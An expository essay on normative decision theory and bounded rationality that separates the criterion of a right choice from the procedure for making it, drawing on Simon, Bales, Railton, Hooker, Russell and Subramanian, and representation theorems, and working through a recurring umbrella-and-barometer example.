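# What an Agent Should Choose and How a Bounded Mind Produces the Choice

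## What decision theory prescribes and what limits a real agent

Decision theory is the mathematical study of choice, mostly under uncertainty, where the agent cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Descriptive decision theory studies how people actually choose, and normative decision theory studies which choices are rational. The standard normative rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

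That rule specifies which option to choose but not how to find it, and every agent (the field's word for anything that makes choices) has to find it with limited time, memory, attention and computing power. So what an agent should choose is a separate question from how a mind with such limits should go about choosing, and the answers can differ.

### Expected utility

The rule began in 1654, when Blaise Pascal, corresponding with Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, proposed valuing a gamble at its average payout in money. Buchak's *Decision Theory* lists problems with this proposal. For example, an even chance of two dollars has an average payout of one dollar, but nobody should stake their last dollar on it if losing means going without food. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging satisfaction, or utility, instead, because money brings less satisfaction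 the more of it one has. Later theorists let utility vary from person to person and apply to outcomes of any kind, not only sums of money. Philosophers still argue over whether utility measures something in the mind, such as strength of desire, or only summarizes a person's preferences.

A decision problem in the modern form has a few parts. There are the options open to the agent. There are states: conditions outside the agent's control that affect how things turn out. An option and a state together fix an outcome. The agent gives each state S a probability p(S), and each outcome, the result of option A in state S, a utility u(A, S). The expected utility of an option is then

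EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(A, S),

with the sum running over all the states.

A common example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose taking the umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather, since its owner stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The chance of rain is 0.3.

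| | Dry (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Leaving the umbrella scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the rule favours taking it, which scores 8. The two options tie when the chance of rain is 0.2, and taking the umbrella scores higher when rain is more likely than that. On seven such mornings in ten, the day stays dry and the umbrella is a nuisance. Taking it is still the right choice under the rule, which depends on what the agent believes when choosing, not on how the day turns out. The rule also takes the values 8, 10 and 0 as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

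Three people have these same values and face this same chance of rain. Ruth writes out the table, does the sum and picks up her umbrella. Omar sees dark clouds and follows his rule of taking an umbrella when the clouds are dark. Ivy takes her umbrella without looking out of the window, because she takes it every day.

All three have made the choice with the highest expected utility, but the table can't show which of them thought well. Ruth may have wasted five minutes on a trifle, and Omar may have a good rule or may have been lucky this time. The table contains only options, states, probabilities and utilities, none of which describes anyone's thinking. This omission is deliberate. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* treats maximizing expected utility as "a way of assessing the results" of decision procedures, not as one of them, and a rational agent need not even have the concept.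 Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, likewise holds that an action can be rational by the theory's standards even if the agent never used the theory. In this sense, expected utility is a criterion, a claim about what makes a choice rational, rather than a decision procedure, the steps someone follows to arrive at one.

On a different morning, the three would not all make the same choice. Under a clear sky, with a 0.05 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 9.5, and Ivy, who takes it anyway, gives up 1.5. Her choice that day is a mistake by the theory's standard. It is harder to say whether having the habit was a mistake, because that depends on how often the sky is clear and how much effort it would take Ivy to look and decide every morning, and neither figure is in the table.

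### The bounded agent

The umbrella problem has only two options and two states, so Ruth can solve it with a little arithmetic, but most problems are bigger. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon listed what the classical rules require of an agent. It must be able to specify every possible outcome, put a definite pay-off on each, and rank any outcome against any other. It must also either know what each option will bring or attach definite probabilities to the possibilities. Simon knew of no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He admitted that his own evidence was casual, and he allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind.

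Simon's target was "economic man", the figure in economic theory who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which action serves them best. Simon wanted to replace this figure's "global rationality" with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information that organisms can get and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" in their environments. A bounded agent is one whose time, memory, attention and computing power are limited.

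Simon also counted some of an agent's own limits among its circumstances. Any problem of choosing well has fixed conditions that the agent must accept, and he wrote that some of these may lie "within the skin". An animal's top speed limits what it can do, and its computing capacity limits which choices it can work out. Simon also distinguished the alternatives open to an organism from the smaller set it considers.

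He then distinguished the question of how an agent should behave given its limits from the question of how to extend its capabilities so that it could act more rationally by the standard of a fuller model. The label "bounded rationality", which Simon introduced a little later, still has a related ambiguity. Icard (2023) explains in *Resource Rationality* that some researchers use it for the ways in which people fall short of the ideal, while others use it for a separate standard that suits limited agents better. Omar's rule about clouds is at best a tolerable lapse from Ruth's arithmetic on the first reading, but on the second it might be exactly what he ought to be doing.

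### Limits of information and limits of computation

Simon's statement mentions information and computation together, but expected utility theory copes with the two very differently.

Decision theory can handle missing information by using probabilities. Ruth does not know whether it will rain, and the 0.3 expresses that. The theory also gives a way to calculate the value of learning more. With a perfect forecast, she would leave the umbrella at home on dry days and take it on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. That is 1.4 more than the 8 she can get without the forecast, so she should be willing to give up as much as 1.4 in utility to get it.

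Decision theory makes no allowance for the effort of computation. The clearest example comes from Leonard Savage, whose work in the 1950s gave the theory its best-known form, and is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. A sensible person who had to bet on a remote digit of π without having computed it would treat the ten digits as equally likely. This violates the theory's rules of probability, which assign probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what the agent already accepts. Every digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the right digit must get probability 1 and the other nine must get 0. To comply, the bettor has to compute the digit, even when computing it costs more than the prize is worth.

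This assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The bettor on π has all the facts she needs but hasn't worked out what they imply, so a forecast would not help her. Chess players face the same problem. They see the whole board and know all the rules, and every position is won, lost or drawn. But Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, which is far too many for a player to check.

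One could try to repair the theory by including the time and effort of thinking in the sum. Savage considered this and suspected that it would lead to paradox, though he admitted that he could not show it. The Stanford entry describes several other responses. I. J. Good proposed that the bettor imagine someone who knows the digit and keeps it secret, since one can be consistently uncertain about what another person knows. This preserves the one-in-ten probabilities, but they are now about what that person knows. A more conservative response keeps omniscience as the ideal and measures how far a real person's probabilities stray from it. The bettor can then score her incoherence, but she still has no guidance on whether to start computing.

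Expected utility may still be right about which option is best. A chess player with a winning strategy has a decisive reason to play it, as Icard points out, and the difficulty of finding the strategy does not obviously remove that reason. Sometimes it just takes a lot of work to discover what one ought to do. The example of the digit of π shows that the theory assumes this work is already done.

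In practice, an agent has to draw up a decision table before doing any arithmetic. Ruth's table has two states. It leaves out the wind that might wreck the umbrella and the chance that she forgets it on the train, though she may know about both. Savage called a problem that includes everything relevant to the agent a "grand world" problem, and called the coarser versions that people solve "small worlds". Thoma reports James Joyce's view that an agent is rational to rely on a small world to the extent that she has good reason to believe the grand world would yield the same answer. Thoma also sees a case for a looser standard, under which an agent who wants guidance might reasonably settle for the small world even when she is fairly sure that the answers differ, if the small world's answer is close enough and the full analysis would take too much thought.

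### Three uses of the theory

How much this matters depends on what decision theory is being used for. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three uses in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, as Buchak (2009) explains in a review of the book. An agent can use the theory to guide her own action, as Ruth does. An onlooker can use it to assess a choice, as a friend might when asking whether Omar was right to take his umbrella. An observer can use it to explain or predict behaviour, as a shopkeeper might when estimating from the forecast how many people will want umbrellas.

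Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can serve all three purposes, and Buchak finds this largely convincing. An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the conflict. They told people that a disease threatened 600 lives. People tended to prefer a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same two programmes as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, people tended to prefer the gamble. A theory for assessing these choices has to treat the two descriptions as the same problem, whereas predicting the choices requires a theory that distinguishes between the descriptions.

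Guiding action is the use that directly raises the question of implementation, meaning the cognitive or physical process that carries out a decision procedure in a particular agent. Somebody has to carry out the advice to maximize expected utility, so Thoma requires that ordinary agents be able to solve the problems an action-guiding theory sets. The friend who judges Omar's choice doesn't need him to be able to solve them, because she can work out the expected utilities at leisure and compare them with what he did. The shopkeeper doesn't need his customers to be able to solve them either, so long as they behave as if they were maximizing something, although anyone who wants to explain how they arrive at their choices will have to examine the process that produces them.

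Bermúdez would judge the friend more strictly. For him, assessment covers how the agent set up the problem, including whether he noticed all the options, so it already covers part of the agent's thinking. He also argues that the theory's uses cannot be separated. People ought to bring their beliefs and values into line with the theory, he reasons, only because they deliberate with them, so a theory that cannot guide deliberation has no authority as a standard for assessing the results either. If he is right, a standard that bounded agents cannot follow is also doubtful as a standard for assessing their choices.

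Buchak disagrees, because onlookers regularly judge things the agent was in no position to deliberate about, including the framing of the problem, so their verdicts must rest on something other than the theory's usefulness to the agent. She thinks Bermúdez's link could be kept by assessing people only on what they do with the facts available to them, but this would give a weaker and more personal notion of what they ought to do. Her argument depends on facts the agent can't access, while Thoma reaches a similar separation by considering computation. In Thoma's view, expected utility could be a good theory of which actions are rational but a bad guide to action, if most people are poor at working out their expected utilities and do better with simpler methods. In that case, Omar should keep his rule about clouds, and Ruth's arithmetic would still be the way to check his choices.

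## The criterion of a right choice and the procedure for making it

If Omar keeps his rule about clouds and Ruth's arithmetic remains the way to check his choices, the standard for choosing is different from the method of choosing. Moral philosophers worked out the case for separating the two while arguing about utilitarianism, the family of theories in which conduct is judged by its contribution to overall well-being. Under act utilitarianism, the most direct of these theories, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more well-being overall, and wrong otherwise.

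Act utilitarianism looks hopeless as advice, because every effect of an act counts, however distant, and nobody can foresee them all. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives the example of Hitler's ancestors, who could not have known that having children would contribute to the Holocaust. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that such complaints fail because the people who make them do not distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. He restated the argument in a 1973 Polish article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should one expect of act utilitarianism?").

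### Bales's argument

Some of the complaints Bales considered are about time and information. A person who takes the time to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has, in effect, chosen to leave him. It is also unclear when she may stop comparing, since there are always more trivial acts to consider, such as taking one or two steps to the left.

Other critics saw an infinite regress. Suppose someone has to choose between A and B and stops to calculate. Calculating is a third thing she could do, C, so she ought to consider whether to do A, B or C. Considering that is a fourth thing, D, and so on without end. J. J. C. Smart, a leading act utilitarian, answered that people can follow rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, when they have no time to think or would gain too little by it. The critics replied that a person must still decide each time whether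 to follow the rule or examine the case, so the regress starts again.

Richard Brandt asked what would happen if everyone reasoned as an act utilitarian. He imagined a Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government wants people to save gas and electricity by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone will comply, that a few warm rooms will make no difference to the war, and that he will be much more comfortable at 70°F. But if everyone reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

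Bales thought that these arguments and the usual replies to them rested on the same confusion. His own argument can be put in six steps.

1. An account of rightness states the feature that all right acts, and only right acts, have, and that makes them right.
2. A decision procedure is a method for picking out the right act from those open to an agent, under a description the agent can use.
3. An account of rightness can be true without supplying any such method.
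4. Act utilitarianism, as its defenders usually state it, is an account of rightness. Accepting it does not commit anyone in advance to estimating and comparing consequences.
5. The complaints show, at most, that estimating and comparing consequences is a bad way to pick out the acts that act utilitarianism counts as right.
6. So even if the complaints are sound, they do not show that act utilitarianism is false.

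The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Bales supported with a trivial example. All right acts, and no others, have the property of being right, but knowing this doesn't help a Frenchman decide whether to turn up the gas. The first step goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious. The gods' love might then identify exactly the pious acts without making them pious. Likewise, a rule of thumb could identify most of the right acts without helping to make them right.

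The fourth step is open to challenge on historical grounds. Smart himself wrote that the utilitarian criterion was meant to help people choose. Bales replied that if utilitarians have confused the criterion with the procedure, somebody should tell them, and there is no reason to keep past mistakes in the theory. The older utilitarians may not have been confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* quotes Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, the classic defenders of the theory, each denying that people should always have the general good in mind when they act.

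Bales also noticed that the critics need the criterion to state their complaint. When they call a procedure self-defeating for an act utilitarian, they are claiming that it fails to find the acts that act utilitarianism counts as right. In the case of the drowning man, for example, they assume that rescuing him would have been best.

The criterion also avoids the regress, because it does not by itself require an agent to deliberate before every act. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) describes how someone could avoid the regress in practice. She can develop standing dispositions to give a decision more or less time, depending on how important it seems, how much information she has and how predictable the outcome is, so that she need not ask each time how long to think.

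Brandt's Frenchman is a harder case. Bales replied that the Frenchman's excuse depends on most people complying, so it cannot hold for everyone at once. If everyone still reasons as he does, from assumptions that each finds reasonable, the fault lies in their procedure. But Bales granted that if under act utilitarianism it is right for a few people to keep warm while the rest go cold, Brandt has found a serious gap in it as an account of rightness. Separating the criterion from the procedure defends a theory only against complaints that it is hard to use, so it does not help a theory that counts wrong acts as right.

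### From right acts to rational choices

The argument also applies, with few changes, to expected utility theory, and it supports Thoma's view that the theory could be right about which choices are rational and still be a bad guide to making them. Simon's doubt that people could do the computations is a reason against calculating expected utilities as a way to choose, but it doesn't settle whether the option with the highest expected utility is the one people have most reason to choose.

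Simon's doubt has plenty of support. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, lists much the same requirements as Simon and adds that the information may not be worth getting. He imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles while losing forty-five minutes every working day by walking to work. The lost time soon outweighs any likely difference between the bicycles. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry, and tend to underestimate harms to others from acts that would benefit themselves.

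Expected utility differs in one relevant way from Bales's version of act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that in fact turns out best. Under Bales's theory, even a perfect calculator would often choose wrongly, because she could not see the future. Expected utility accounts for her ignorance through the probabilities, so a perfect calculator who knew her own probabilities and utilities would always choose correctly. Any remaining gap between the criterion and a good procedure comes from the difficulty of thinking. Railton also states his theory in terms of actual outcomes, but he notes that the main arguments would work with expected value, because deliberating about the best outcome may not itself maximize expected value.

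The gap between criterion and procedure is also harder to accept for rationality than for morality. It seems natural to allow that someone did the morally right thing without being in a position to know it. Calling someone irrational for skipping a calculation she had no time to do sounds harsher, because people usually judge rationality from the agent's point of view. Anyone who defends the gap has to show that it gives sensible results when an agent has all the evidence and merely fails to think it through.

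### Four kinds of morning

Suppose Omar, Ruth and Ivy each have a barometer, which measures air pressure. A falling reading often comes before rain. Every morning, each of them looks at the sky and the barometer. There is either a dark cloud or no cloud, and the barometer is either falling or steady, so there are four kinds of morning. Taking the umbrella still has a utility of 8, and leaving it still has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet.

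| Kind of morning | Share of mornings | Chance of rain | Expected utility of taking | Expected utility of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, falling | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8 | 3 | Take |
| Dark, steady | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 | 7 | Take |
| Clear, falling | 0.1 | 0.25 | 8 | 7.5 | Take |
| Clear, steady | 0.6 | 0.05 | 8 | 9.5 | Leave |

Taking the umbrella is right by the criterion on every kind of morning except the clear and steady one. Someone who always chose correctly would average 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 8.9.

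Omar follows his rule about clouds and ignores the barometer, so he makes the right choice on three of the four kinds of morning. On clear mornings when the barometer is falling, he leaves the umbrella behind and gets 7.5 instead of 8. This happens one morning in ten, so his average is 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 8.85, only 0.05 less than if he always made the right choice.

Ruth uses both facts and always makes the right choice. Suppose the effort of using the second fact lowers her utility by 0.1 each time, while the effort of acting on a single fact is negligible. Her average utility after effort is then 8.9 − 0.1 = 8.8, which is lower than Omar's.

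On dark mornings the umbrella is the right choice whatever the barometer reads, so Ruth could give the extra thought only to clear mornings, which make up 0.7 of the total. Her average effort would then fall to 0.07.

| Procedure | Average before effort | Average effort | Average after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella (Ivy) | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Use the barometer only | 8.80 | 0 | 8.80 |
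| Use the sky only (Omar) | 8.85 | 0 | 8.85 |
| Use both facts every morning (Ruth) | 8.90 | 0.10 | 8.80 |
| Use both facts on clear mornings only | 8.90 | 0.07 | 8.83 |

Omar's rule still does best, but this depends on how much thinking subtracts from the result. If considering the second fact subtracted less than about 0.07, Ruth's economical method would beat his rule, and if she practised until the extra thought subtracted nothing, she would get the full 8.9.

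Now take a single clear, falling morning. Omar has seen the sky and he has seen the barometer, so he isn't short of evidence. Given what he has seen, the chance of rain is 0.25 and taking the umbrella is worth half a unit more than leaving it. He leaves it. By the criterion he has made the wrong choice, and he has made it by following the best procedure available to him. (Whether the good rule excuses the wrong act is a further question.)

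If the barometer were in a locked room, Omar would know only that the sky was clear. Across all clear mornings, the chance of rain is 0.055 / 0.7, or about 0.08, so leaving the umbrella would be worth about 9.2 on his evidence, and his choice would be right. He does the same thing in both versions, but his choice is a mistake only when he has seen the barometer, because only then does he fail to use a fact he has.

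Omar cannot save the extra thought for the mornings when it matters, because identifying those mornings takes the same thought. On a clear morning with a falling barometer, thinking harder would bring him 8 − 0.1 = 7.9, against the 7.5 he gets from the rule. On the other nine mornings in ten, it would be wasted. To tell the mornings apart, he would have to notice that the sky was clear and the barometer falling, and see that the combination mattered. Railton makes the same point about emergencies. A person disposed to help at once, without deliberating, will sometimes do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. She may still be right to have the disposition, because no one can develop a readiness to act fast in exactly the cases where acting fast is best.

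### Self-effacing criteria

The only reason to prefer Omar's rule to Ruth's method is that it yields more expected utility, yet someone who follows the rule does not calculate expected utilities. A criterion is self-effacing if, by its own standard, an agent should use some other procedure to choose. The term comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Parfit in distinguishing self-effacing criteria from self-refuting ones, and illustrates the difference with stock investments. The criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way for most people to choose may be to buy an index fund and stop comparing stocks.

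There is no contradiction in this, because adopting a procedure is something a person does, so a criterion for assessing what people do applies to it too. The investor buys the index fund because return is what counts.

Railton gives the fullest account of how someone might live with a self-effacing criterion. He discusses consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how much good it brings about, whether or not the good consists only of well-being. Subjective consequentialism, as he defines it, is the view that one should always try to work out which act would do most good and then act on the answer. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do most good, however the agent arrives at it. What he calls a sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life that meets the objective standard but has no special attachment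 to any one way of making decisions.

Railton introduces the idea with a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about the score. He follows the advice, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He has not deceived himself, and he still aims to win, because he would have dropped the new attitude if his play had got worse. Railton describes this as a counterfactual condition. The player does not always act for the sake of winning, but he would not go on as he does if it were incompatible with winning. Omar meets a similar condition if he would abandon his rule after finding that it left him wet too often.

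Omar's rule saves effort by leaving a fact out, so a faster thinker would not need it. Thinking faster would not help the tennis player, though, because attending to the aim spoils the performance. Railton gives several examples of this kind, including a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of keeping his concentration.

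Eggleston describes an act utilitarian view on which the best procedure for most people in ordinary life is to value honesty, promises and friendship for their own sakes, and to feel guilty at the thought of setting them aside even when convinced that doing so would maximize well-being. He warns against picturing such procedures as a set of tips, like those of a shopper who picks tomatoes by colour and firmness to find the tastiest. Omar's rule is such a tip, since he would feel no guilt about breaking it if someone told him it was going to rain.

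At the extreme, a criterion might recommend that people stop believing it. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not use a Kantian morality, which is a morality of duty that does not judge acts by their results. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. (Causal decision theory, the form of expected utility theory that looks only at what an act brings about, can be self-effacing too when others respond to how an agent decides.)

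Railton denies that the demon would refute consequentialism. Whether a theory is true is a different question from whether it is good to accept it, and philosophers generally recognize this difference for theories on other subjects. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* accepts the distinction even though it defends basing morality on rules. It faults one argument for that view because the argument assumes that the moral theory with the best effects when people accept it must also be the correct one.

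Many philosophers object that morality is special because a true moral theory must be one that people could recognize and teach openly. Railton answers that this requirement begs the question, since it exempts teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences. He adds that a demon could make any procedure have bad consequences, and that another demon could increase abuse and manipulation whenever people acted on Kant's principle. He acknowledges that the issue deserves fuller discussion. Eggleston lists the loss of a publicly affirmed morality among the standing objections to separating the criterion from the procedure. Whatever its force in ethics, the objection has little bearing on Omar, because his umbrella policy doesn't have to guide anyone else.

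### Whether a criterion has to guide

Even if a self-effacing criterion can be true, it may seem useless. Bales imagined the Frenchman being told that he should turn up the gas if and only if this would maximize utility, and answering that this was not what he wanted to know. One can fairly reply that the theory is only an account of rightness, so its being useless to him doesn't make it false. But that reply doesn't help him decide whether to turn up the gas.

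Bales replied with an analogy. Someone trapped in a burning building would die in the flames if she stopped to calculate from Newton's laws whether a jump from a first-floor window would kill her, but nobody concludes from this that the laws are no help in dealing with the physical world. The analogy holds only because people use Newton's laws in other situations, such as when an engineer designs a fire escape in advance. A criterion of right choice needs some comparable use to answer the charge that it is idle.

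Bales admitted that he did not know how an act utilitarian could tell in every case which act was best. He advised considering what had worked in similar situations, or asking theorists for reliable procedures. He proposed using the criterion to evaluate these rules of thumb and policies. A rule is effective, he wrote, if accepting it increases the number of acts that the theory counts as right.

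Counting right choices gives the wrong result for the umbrellas. Ruth makes the right choice about her umbrella every morning and Omar makes it on nine mornings in ten, so her procedure counts as better, even though his produces more total value once her effort is included. Hooker compares the two measures with a starker example. One procedure leads to 990 acts that do the most good possible and 10 that are disastrous, while another leads to 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best. The second procedure never produces a right act, but it may well do more good. Hooker thinks that measuring by value is truer to the spirit of consequentialism. The same reasoning applies to expected utility, since someone who cares about how things go has no separate reason to care how many of their choices are right.

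An agent can use a criterion based on value to decide when to replace a procedure. Suppose Omar moves to the coast, where clear, falling mornings are three times as common and make up 0.3 of the total, while clear, steady ones drop to 0.4. The chances of rain on each kind of morning stay the same. His rule now averages 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 8.45. Using both facts every morning averages 8.6 before effort and 8.5 after it, so he should give up his rule. He could not have worked this out from the rule alone. He needed the values, the probabilities, the value lost to effort, and a standard for combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the consequentialist criterion on the same grounds, as a way to choose among procedures and refine them when circumstances change.

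Hooker compares moral procedures by their results and arrives at a familiar set of rules, which forbid attacking people, stealing, breaking promises and lying. They also require people to take special care of their own children and friends, to do some good for others in general, and to prevent disasters even when this means breaking another rule. Calculating the best act every time would do worse, partly because of the effort and errors already described, and partly because people could not trust neighbours who would rob them whenever robbery seemed likely to have the best results. The rules have to be few and fairly simple, since teaching them to people and getting people to care about them also takes time and effort.

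These rules sometimes pick the wrong act, just as Omar's does. In Hooker's example, a boss asks an employee whether she left work early the day before. She did, nobody saw her, and the truth will annoy the boss and create tension. No disaster is at stake, so she follows the rule against lying and admits she left early. If lying had the higher expected value, her honest answer was wrong by the act-consequentialist standard, although the same standard supports the rule she followed.

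Hooker finds this conflict troubling enough to change the criterion. On his view, rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose widespread acceptance would have the greatest expected value. The employee therefore did nothing wrong. A similar view about umbrellas would make Omar's choice right on clear, falling mornings, because it follows the best rule for him. Railton resists the change in ethics because he suspects that rule-consequentialism could require acts that accord with the best rules but have terrible results, for example when other people do not follow those rules. Hooker includes a rule about preventing disasters to exclude such cases, and it probably excludes the worst of them.

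A smaller difficulty is that someone who adopts the rule-based criterion can still count Omar's half-unit as a loss when comparing rules, but can no longer call the choice that loses it a mistake. Yet if Omar stopped at the door and thought of the barometer, he would have a reason to go back for his umbrella. Expected utility, applied to the single choice, accounts for that reason directly, whereas the rule-based criterion can account for it only through a better rule that covers it.

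Using a criterion to choose between procedures requires somebody to know how well each procedure does. This knowledge is hard to get under act utilitarianism about actual consequences, because the effects of a whole society's honesty, until the end of time, are no easier to foresee than the effects of one lie. Utilitarians reply that, even without examining every consequence, people can have strong reasons to think that some acts, such as a parent torturing and killing his children, will reduce well-being. Expected utility requires less knowledge. Omar needs only a rough record of past mornings and a sense of how much effort the thinking takes. He can make the comparison once and rely on it for as long as the weather pattern holds. If the comparison took 5 units of effort, his advantage of 0.05 a morning over Ruth's daily method would make up for it in a hundred days.

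## One pattern of choice, many mechanisms

Omar's rule and Ruth's arithmetic sometimes lead to different choices, so Omar can compare them by their results. Some other procedures share no steps but always lead to the same choice. Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one of these procedures to another, apart from any difference in effort.

### Functions, programs and machines

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give exact definitions that separate what an agent does from how it does it. They begin outside the agent. A percept is whatever the agent takes in at one moment, and an agent function f assigns an action to every sequence of percepts that the agent might have had so far:

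f(O₀, O₁, ..., Oₜ) = Aₜ

Here Oₜ and Aₜ are the percept and action at time t. The function only maps each history of percepts to an action, like a two-column table, so something can have an agent function without thinking.

The agent contains an architecture and a program. The architecture, M, is a machine that runs programs one time step at a time. At each step it takes the program, the agent's internal state (roughly, its memory) and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. The agent program, l, is one of the programs that M can run. Running l on M determines what the agent would do after every possible sequence of percepts, so l implements an agent function, written Agent(l, M).

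A program on a given machine implements exactly one function, but many programs can implement the same function. In the last section's example of four kinds of morning, the right choice is to leave the umbrella if the sky is clear and the barometer is steady, and to take it otherwise. At least three quite different programs make the right choice every time.

| Program | What it stores | What it does on a clear, falling morning |
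|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Four entries, one for each kind of morning | Finds the entry for "clear, falling", which is "take" |
| Calculation | Four chances of rain and three utilities | Compares 8 with 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and picks the larger |
| Rule | "Leave it only if clear and steady" | Finds that the barometer is not steady and takes the umbrella |

Only the calculation represents a chance of rain. The stored table and the rule contain no probabilities or utilities, yet their choices also maximize expected utility. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the utility function defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve, and an agent can score well on that function without representing it.

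Two programs can make the same choices and still implement different agent functions, because the function covers every time step, including those when the agent does nothing because it is still thinking. If Ruth's calculation takes five minutes and the rule takes a second, they implement different functions, even though both choose the umbrella. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would pick the best move in any position, but in a tournament it would lose on time.

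Slowness therefore affects the agent function, but effort may not. Russell and Subramanian value an agent by the history it brings about in its environment, so the 0.1 units of utility that Ruth loses by thinking would count only if they affected what she did or when she did it. The last section subtracted that loss directly. Scored that way, two programs with the same agent function can differ in value, so someone who cares only about results still has a reason to ask which one is running.

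Whether two programs implement the same function also depends on the range of circumstances over which we compare them. Suppose a heavier umbrella lowers the utility of taking it from 8 to 7.2. Once Ruth puts the new number into her calculation, she leaves the umbrella at home on clear, falling mornings, because 7.5 is more than 7.2. The stored table and the rule still produce the old choice until somebody rewrites them.

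### What a representation theorem establishes

A person can be described as maximizing expected utility even if she follows a rule that mentions neither probability nor utility. Representation theorems give this description an exact meaning. Frank Ramsey produced an early one in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern another in 1944, and Leonard Savage a third in 1954.

Ramsey proposed using people's preferences to measure how strongly they believe things. Buchak explains his method with a coin. Suppose someone wants a prize and cares how the coin lands only because it determines whether she wins. If she is indifferent between winning on heads and winning on tails, she must believe in each result to degree 0.5. If she would rather win on heads, she must think heads more likely.

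Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to recover utilities from preferences among gambles with known probabilities. Suppose Ruth likes a dry day without the umbrella best and getting wet least, and we assign those outcomes utilities of 10 and 0. If she is indifferent between a day with the umbrella and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability 0.8 and the worst otherwise, carrying the umbrella must have a utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary. Utilities of 100, 0 and 80 would describe her equally well, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

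Savage recovered probabilities and utilities together. He defined an act as an assignment of an outcome to every state, so that leaving the umbrella assigns a pleasant walk to dry days and a soaking to wet ones. His theorem has this form: if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that, for any acts A and B,

the agent finds A at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

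The transitivity axiom requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Together, the axioms also rule out preferring an act that turns out worse than the alternative in some possible states and better in none.

The theorem establishes that suitable functions exist, without showing that the agent has anything like them in mind or that she multiplies and adds. It would also apply to a person who had settled all her preferences by habit, if the habits happened to satisfy the axioms.

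The theorems also require far more than four choices about an umbrella. If the chance of rain on dark, falling mornings were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the same four choices would still be right, so we can't tell from them which number someone believes. Savage's agent has preferences among a huge range of acts, most of which she will never get to perform.

Two people can share all the same preferences and still arrive at them differently. Buchak cites the philosopher Lyle Zynda's example of someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability and who does not maximize expected utility relative to them, but who has the same preferences as someone who does. Suppose a man believes in a dry day to degree 0.49 and in rain to degree 0.09. These add up to 0.58 rather than 1, so they cannot be probabilities. But if he weights each utility by the square root of his belief, he weights the dry outcome by 0.7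 and the wet one by 0.3, and he values leaving the umbrella at 7, just as Ruth does on a dark, steady morning. If he does this with all his beliefs, no choice will distinguish him from her.

Omar's choices also fit more than one description. In the last section, his choice on clear mornings with a falling barometer counted as a mistake. An onlooker could instead describe him as someone who thinks the barometer is irrelevant and puts the chance of rain at about 0.08 on every clear morning. On this description, he maximizes expected utility every day and makes no mistakes. Offering him bets on the weather might show which description is right, but it might also make him think about the barometer and so stop following his usual rule.

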